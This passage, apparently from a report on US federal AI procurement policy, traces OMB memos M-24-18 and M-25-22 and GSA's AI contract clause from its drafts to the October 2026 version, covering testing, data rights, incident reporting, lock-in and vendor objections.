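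SIIA thought existing purchasing processes were good enough and pointed to the "AI service cards" that its members publish, which explain a product's intended use and how it applies machine learning. The Chamber's similar list of critical documentation included intended uses, inappropriate uses, known risks and advice on managing them. Most of this falls under just one of OMB's categories, and a card written for all customers can't show how a product performs on the people a particular agency serves.

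Under M-24-18, contracts must let an agency evaluate a product's performance and risks regularly, for example every quarter. In independent evaluations, the agency must use data that it has defined itself. As far as practicable, this data should resemble the data the system will handle in use, and the vendor should not have access to it. A vendor that has seen the test data can tune its product to those cases, and a high score is then a poor guide to how the product will perform on new ones.

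Contracts must also give the agency enough access and time for any required real-world testing, and specify what tests the vendor will run and how often. They must not stop the agency from disclosing its testing methods and results. Where appropriate, they must require the vendor to provide either bias test results, with the demographics of the groups tested, or an equivalent outside assessment.

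OMB offered agencies a less demanding alternative to doing their own real-world testing. They may accept regular results from the vendor's tests, with enough detail for someone to verify or reproduce them "if practicable". An agency short of staff will find this tempting, but it means relying on the vendor to test its own product.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had proposed that vendors check their models against existing safety standards while agencies assess the intended use. OMB divided the work similarly, but agencies can also check the vendor's part. The Chamber also warned that the science of evaluating models was too young for a standard assessment, and OMB did not prescribe one.

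OMB went further than the bill on testing by keeping test data from vendors and protecting the agency's freedom to publish results. Raj had advised requiring tests during the solicitation, but neither the bill nor the memo did so. The memo strongly encouraged, but did not require, "show, don't tell" methods such as demonstrations and trials with several vendors.

Agencies must stop using rights-impacting or safety-impacting AI if they can't adequately implement the required safeguards, unless they have a waiver. The bill did not expressly require this. For smaller failures, agencies should consider terms that require the vendor to retrain a model, meet performance standards before releasing a new version, or return to the previous version if the new one doesn't meet them.

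OMB added recommendations for systems that identify people by their faces, fingerprints or other physical traits. Vendors should submit facial recognition systems to NIST's tests where feasible. Contracts should address whether the vendor obtained its training data lawfully and require logs that let the agency audit the system's matches.

### Incidents and appeals

Agencies must, "to the greatest extent practicable", require vendors to have a process for reporting serious incidents and malfunctions. The vendor must report within 72 hours of when it reasonably believes an incident occurred, or in "a timely manner based on the severity of the incident", so the 72-hour limit is not firm. Each agency decides what counts as serious. OMB's examples include deaths, direct harm to people's rights and the loss of mission-critical equipment.

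*OMB Requirements for AI Acquisition Will Impact Government Contractors* (2024), by lawyers at Wiley who advise contractors, called the memo's requirements "fairly prescriptive" and warned that the 72-hour rule might add another deadline to those contractors already face after cyberattacks and other incidents. The complaint is reasonable, especially since a company with ten agency customers could face ten definitions of a serious incident. OMB's answer was that agencies could work together to harmonize the rule and should align their criteria with the vendor's own quality management system.

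The Senate bill took a simpler approach by not requiring vendors to report an incident twice if it also qualified for reporting under federal information security law. The bill would also have required vendors to explain the cause of an incident, which OMB did not ask for, but it set no reporting deadline in hours.

For rights-impacting AI, contracts must also give the agency any access or information it needs from the vendor to notify people of adverse decisions and handle their appeals. The U.S. Chamber supported appeals as long as people appealed to the agency and officials protected vendors' intellectual property. OMB put agencies in charge of appeals but gave no specific instructions on protecting intellectual property during them.

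### General-use generative AI

Agencies often buy a chatbot before they know all the ways staff will use it, which makes it hard to apply rules that depend on the use. OMB therefore wrote separate terms for "general use enterprise-wide generative AI". These systems serve more than one part of an agency, or several agencies, and their tasks are too varied to define before purchase. The terms also cover a generative tool that a vendor adds to an existing contract, for example as part of a cloud service.

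Contracts for these systems must require the vendor to:

- document its testing before and after deployment, the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave), and what it did about any problems
- document how it trained and evaluated the model, including the data, the labor behind the data, the computing power and the model's architecture
- make realistic AI-generated images, audio and video identifiable, for instance with watermarks
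- use best practices to prevent harmful or illegal output, and best efforts to remove known child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images from the training data

The red-teaming documents should be detailed enough for the agency to understand the basis for the conclusions and, where feasible, reproduce the results. OMB encouraged agencies to ask about nine kinds of risk, including help with chemical or biological weapons, privacy violations and false output. Agencies may count testing by the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a government body, as part of the evidence. OMB did not set a minimum amount of red-teaming or a passing score, so a vendor that did little testing and reported this honestly could probably comply.

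Agencies must also compare products on performance, cost and safety, and must not prefer a proprietary model over an open-source one just because it is proprietary. They must consider requiring protections against misuse by their own staff, such as monitoring tools or a model that refuses certain prompts. They should consider the environmental impact of training and using the system.

The bill's contract terms applied only to high-risk uses, so they would not have covered most general-purpose chatbots. OMB included two subjects that the committee had cut from its June text, model architecture and energy use, though it made only the first mandatory. For generative tools bought for a single narrow task, OMB encouraged agencies to use these terms but did not require them.

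### How long the rules applied

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 24, 2024 | OMB issued M-24-18 |
| November 1, 2024 | Deadline for agencies to identify existing contracts for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI |
| December 1, 2024 | Deadline to bring those contracts into compliance; new contracts for such AI also had to comply |
| March 23, 2025 | The rules began to apply to other AI contracts, through new solicitations and options to extend |
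| April 3, 2025 | OMB replaced the memo, according to Wiley's *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* (2025) |

The rules for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI were in force for about four months. Existing contracts for such AI had to meet M-24-10 and some sections of M-24-18, but not the terms on data rights and lock-in. New contracts for such AI had to follow all of M-24-18 from December 1.

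The rules applied to all other AI contracts for only eleven days. An agency usually needs months to get from a solicitation to an award, so few contracts, if any, could have gone through the whole process in that time. The rules also covered any option to extend an existing contract that an agency exercised in those eleven days. The period was too short to show whether OMB's terms would make suppliers easier to replace, or whether they would scare companies off, as Roberts had feared strict terms might.

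## OMB's second memo and the GSA contract clause: M-25-22 and its use, 2025–2026

Russell Vought, OMB's director under President Trump, signed M-25-22 on April 3, 2025. The new memo kept much of M-24-18 despite the change of president. Its companion memo on how agencies use AI, M-25-21, merged the rights-impacting and safety-impacting categories into one called "high-impact AI". A use is high impact if the AI's output is the primary basis for a decision with a significant effect on, for example, someone's rights, benefits or safety. This test is close to the Senate bill's "principal basis" test and leaves agencies the same loophole.

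### What OMB kept or extended

OMB made the ban on training harder for agencies to leave out. Agencies must have a process for handling data and intellectual property when they buy AI, and contract terms must be consistent with it. The process should ensure that contracts permanently bar vendors from training publicly or commercially available AI on an agency's non-public inputs, or on the outputs, without the agency's explicit consent. Because OMB wrote "should" rather than "must", the ban still isn't strictly compulsory. But an agency that doesn't want it has to omit it from an agency-wide process, which the council of chief AI officers reviews. The ban doesn't cover public data, which probably matters little to agencies, since vendors can usually download that data anyway.

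Contracts must also protect against lock-in, where applicable. OMB's examples, all from M-24-18, are knowledge transfer, portability, rights to code and models, and transparent licensing and pricing. M-25-22 drops the earlier memo's term against egress fees, so a vendor could provide an agency's data in a usable format but charge heavily to transfer it. M-25-22 also has no separate term letting agencies share prices. Instead, OMB told GSA to build an online repository, open only to the executive branch, where agencies can post negotiated prices and standard clauses. A confidentiality term in a contract might still stop them from posting.

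M-25-22 expands on M-24-18 most in testing. M-24-18 required regular evaluation of rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI, and M-25-22 requires it in AI contracts generally. An agency now needs the right to test a document summarizer as well as a model that scores benefit claims. M-25-22 also keeps M-24-18's rule about withholding test data from the vendor.

OMB also added a requirement that agencies test proposed systems "to the greatest extent practicable" when they compare bids. Raj had recommended such testing at the 2023 hearing.

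However, agencies lost some freedom to disclose the results. M-24-18 protected disclosure in general, but M-25-22 protects only "internally disclosing" how the vendor tests and what the tests show. A vendor can therefore negotiate a term that lets officials warn colleagues about a bad result but not publish it. It is also unclear whether "internally" includes other agencies, which may be about to buy the same product.

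### What OMB dropped

M-25-22 omits several of M-24-18's more specific terms. M-25-21 makes up for some of these omissions, but mostly for high-impact AI only, and by placing duties on agencies rather than specifying what they must require from vendors.

| Term in M-24-18 | What M-25-22 has instead | What M-25-21 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Eight categories of vendor information for agencies to consider | Agencies should require enough information to complete an impact assessment | The assessment covers the AI's purpose, data quality and likely effects |
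| Vendor reports of serious incidents, within 72 hours or a timely period | No equivalent | Agencies must monitor high-impact AI, but vendors have no reporting deadline |
| Bias test results or an outside assessment, where appropriate | No equivalent | Agencies must test before deployment and assess effects on civil rights |
| Disclosure about copyrighted training data | No equivalent | No equivalent |
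| No egress fees | Transparent pricing | No equivalent |
| Contract terms for general-use generative AI | OMB promises "playbooks" on types of AI | Each agency must write a policy on using generative AI |
| Information for notices and appeals | Contracts must ensure compliance with M-25-21's safeguards | Agencies must offer people remedies or appeals |

The requirement in the last row lets an agency demand whatever evidence it needs to carry out M-25-21's minimum safeguards for high-impact AI, because contracts must ensure compliance with all of them. Losing the list of what to ask for may matter little to an experienced buyer, but a contracting officer who has never bought AI could easily ask about logins and uptime instead, as Ghani's police departments did.

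Monitoring is a poor substitute for incident reports because an agency can only monitor its own system. M-25-22 doesn't require contracts to make vendors tell the agency about serious faults they discover while serving other customers.

The preference for American AI is new. OMB declared it US policy to "buy American" and to maximize the use of AI developed and produced in the United States, consistent with applicable law. It set no quota or price advantage and did not ban foreign products.

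### When the memo took effect

M-25-22's 180-day waiting period ended on September 30, 2025. Agencies had until December 29 to update their purchasing procedures, but an appendix to the memo sets an earlier deadline of October 20 for the part on data and intellectual property.

Solicitations issued from April 3 to September 29, 2025 fell under neither memo's contract terms, because OMB had already rescinded M-24-18 and M-25-22 did not yet apply. A contract from that period comes under M-25-22 only if the agency later extends it through an option. Other federal rules on privacy and purchasing still applied, and agencies could adopt either memo's terms voluntarily. But the gap lasted almost six months, longer than M-24-18's rules for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI had been in force.

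M-25-22 appears to still be in force as of December 2026. GSA cited it in a draft contract clause that year, and OMB does not seem to have replaced it.

### The order on "unbiased AI"

In July 2025, while agencies were preparing for M-25-22, Trump signed an executive order on "woke AI". It requires agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. In December, OMB followed it with a memo on the documentation that vendors of these models must provide. Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025) lists items such as bias evaluation results or benchmark scores, enterprise-level controls, and changes a vendor makes to the output of a model it didn't develop.

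This brings back some of the evidence that M-25-22 had dropped, but for a different purpose. Ghani and Li wanted buyers to know which groups a system fails. The order is mainly about a model's political slant. A vendor could probably show that its chatbot is neutral on elections without testing whether it works equally well for people with limited English.

### GSA's drafts

GSA set out to put both policies into one contract clause, 552.239-7001. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, GSA intended the clause for its government-wide contracts, which include the Multiple Award Schedule (MAS), a large set of standing contracts from which agencies order commercial products. Unlike an OMB memo, a clause in those contracts binds vendors directly and in the same words, whichever agency places the order.

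GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) refers to M-25-22 in its definition of American AI, but the first draft of the clause, dated March 6, 2026, turned the memo's preference for American AI into a ban on foreign systems. The ban included "any AI components manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-US entities", as quoted in Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors*, so a single foreign open-source component could have disqualified an American product. GSA had planned to add the clause to all new and existing MAS contracts through the next mass update, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026).

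The draft followed M-25-22 more closely on training. It barred vendors from training language models on government data, and it let them use the data only to perform and support the contract unless the contracting officer authorized other uses, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government*.

The draft also gave the government a license to use a contractor's system "for any lawful Government purpose" and said systems "must not refuse to produce data outputs" because of a vendor's discretionary policies. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* connects the draft to the government's dispute with Anthropic, which GSA had removed from the MAS. In the law firm's view, GSA was turning a demand on one company into a standard term for every AI vendor. The firm also pointed out that the ban on refusals conflicted with the draft's requirement of truthful output. Developers often make a model refuse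 a question because it can't answer reliably, so removing the refusal could produce a confident wrong answer.

On June 17, GSA published a much milder draft that covered only large language models. The draft removed the ban on refusals, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the draft also dropped the broad license and added protection for trade secrets and for data that a contractor already owned. The Professional Services Council, an association of government contractors, welcomed these changes and the replacement of the foreign-AI ban with risk-based screening of foreign ownership. It also asked for a phased start (PSC, 2026).

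### What contractors still objected to

The June draft drew over 75 comments, and Palantir asked GSA to withdraw it. One common complaint was about "flowdown", the duty to pass a clause's terms on to subcontractors. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explained in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the draft's terms had to reach developers, operators, integrators and service providers even if they had not signed the main contract.

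This fits open models badly. A company can download one and run it on its own machines, and the developer may never learn that the government is a user, let alone see its data. PSC called the flowdown duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models. Association for Competitive Technology (2026), a trade group, wanted GSA to exempt open-source and open-weight developers that don't host the service. Their argument is strong for the data terms, since a developer can't leak or train on data it never receives. It is weaker for concerns about a model's origin, because a downloaded model still contains any hidden flaws.

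Vendors also objected to the "unbiased AI" terms. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argued that resellers and integrators can't guarantee the neutrality of a model that someone else built. The software industry group BSA asked for "commercially reasonable efforts" and for widely available evaluation methods in place of "undisclosed, bespoke government standards". It also wanted changes to the data portability terms. BSA is right that vendors need to know what they are being judged on, but an agency can publish its criteria and still keep its test questions secret, as M-25-22 recommends.

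### The clause of October 2026

Rather than wait for a formal rule, GSA issued the final text as a class deviation, a departure from its own regulations for a whole class of contracts. Contracting officers could use the text immediately and had to use it from October 19. They may also add it to existing contracts, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). GSA scheduled it for the MAS on November 6. The deviation lasts until GSA rescinds it or replaces it through formal rulemaking, for which it has set no date.

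The clause applies when the government buys a product that has a language model as a material feature and receives or produces government data. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* lists chatbots, agents, and document and productivity tools. Some of these may be common commercial products that M-25-22 exempts. The clause doesn't cover Raj's airstrip detector or a conventional credit-scoring model, even if the use is high impact. For those, an agency has to write its own terms under M-25-22.

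GSA's main terms appear below, each with the policy it matches most closely. Details of several of these terms come from *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), which recommends the same approach to private buyers.

| Subject | What the clause provides | Closest policy |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a model | The vendor makes reasonable efforts to offer the old and new models side by side for at least 30 days (major version) or 15 days (minor version) | M-25-22 on performance standards for new versions |
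| Harmful changes | The vendor gives notice within seven days of identifying a material change that increases bias, weakens safeguards or degrades performance | M-25-22 and the "unbiased AI" order |
| Testing | The government may run its own automated benchmarks on the system its staff actually use | M-25-22 on independent evaluation |
| Records | The vendor summarizes recorded intermediate actions, sources retrieved and access by human reviewers | M-25-22 on documentation |
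| Accuracy | The vendor makes reasonable efforts to have the model prioritize accuracy and objectivity and admit uncertainty | The "unbiased AI" order |
| Violations | The vendor reports a material violation of the clause within 72 hours | Neither; M-24-18 had a similar period for incidents |
| End of contract | The vendor permanently deletes government data and custom work, and documents the deletion | M-25-22 on data handling and closeout |

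The 72-hour reporting rule is narrower than the one in M-24-18. It doesn't require a report if a chatbot gives a veteran dangerously wrong advice but the vendor has broken no term of the clause. If the vendor then finds that it had made the model less truthful, it would have to give notice within seven days, but only if the change was material.

On data, Will's account of the October changes mentions no loosening of the training ban. GSA did let companies that provide hosting, support, security or maintenance see government data, but "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. It also defined "government usage context" as records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its nonpublic activities. For example, a sudden rise in translation requests from one embassy might reveal an operation even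 if outsiders can't read the documents. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, had suggested a similar test in July.

The deletion term could hurt an agency that wants to change vendors, because it covers "fine-tuned model weights", along with backups and derivatives, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. An agency that has paid to tune a model should get a copy before the contract closes, if it has the right to one. The side-by-side trial mainly helps an agency move to the same vendor's next model, so the agency still has to do much of the work of preventing lock-in itself.

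Even that trial depends on who controls the model. If another company retires it, the contractor only has to pass on the notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor when it becomes available. Zava gives the example of Anthropic, which told developers on September 30, 2026 that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30. That left enough time for a 30-day trial, but the clause can't oblige an outside developer to give that much notice.

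The government may suspend use of a model "at any time", according to Will. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed the problem. GSA's term is also far stronger than the one in the Senate bill as reported. In return, GSA capped vendors' liability for decommissioning costs after a termination for cause at 25 percent of the affected order.

### GSA's answer to the objections

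GSA accepted much of the criticism of flowdown. The duties now apply to a subcontractor only if it handles government data, which is close to what Nvidia had proposed: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". Contractors also don't have to pass the foreign-control terms down to open-source components or to "fully open" models, which publish their weights, code and training data. This exception doesn't cover open-weight models, which publish their weights but not their training code and data. Many of the best-known open models are open-weight, so the exception is narrower than it sounds. GSA has a reason for the distinction, since outsiders can inspect how a fully open model was trained.

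GSA also removed most of the "unbiased AI" language, including a ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". Tillipman responded with "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*), and added that the executive order limits how far GSA can go. On request, vendors must still supply documentation and testing methods related to the principles. A GSA spokesperson said the changes would reduce duplicate compliance work and make the clause more workable for commercial companies. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology industry group, saw many improvements but thought some terms could still keep companies out of the federal market.

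Civil liberties groups were relieved too, but worried about what remains. The government can still assess models for any factor it chooses, including "unsolicited ideological content." Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said she did not know exactly what that phrase meant and feared that officials could use it to reject vendors whose content they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology thought the shorter text still left some room for political pressure, though less than before. Their concern is reasonable, because the clause doesn't define a passing result and the government can suspend a model whenever it likes.
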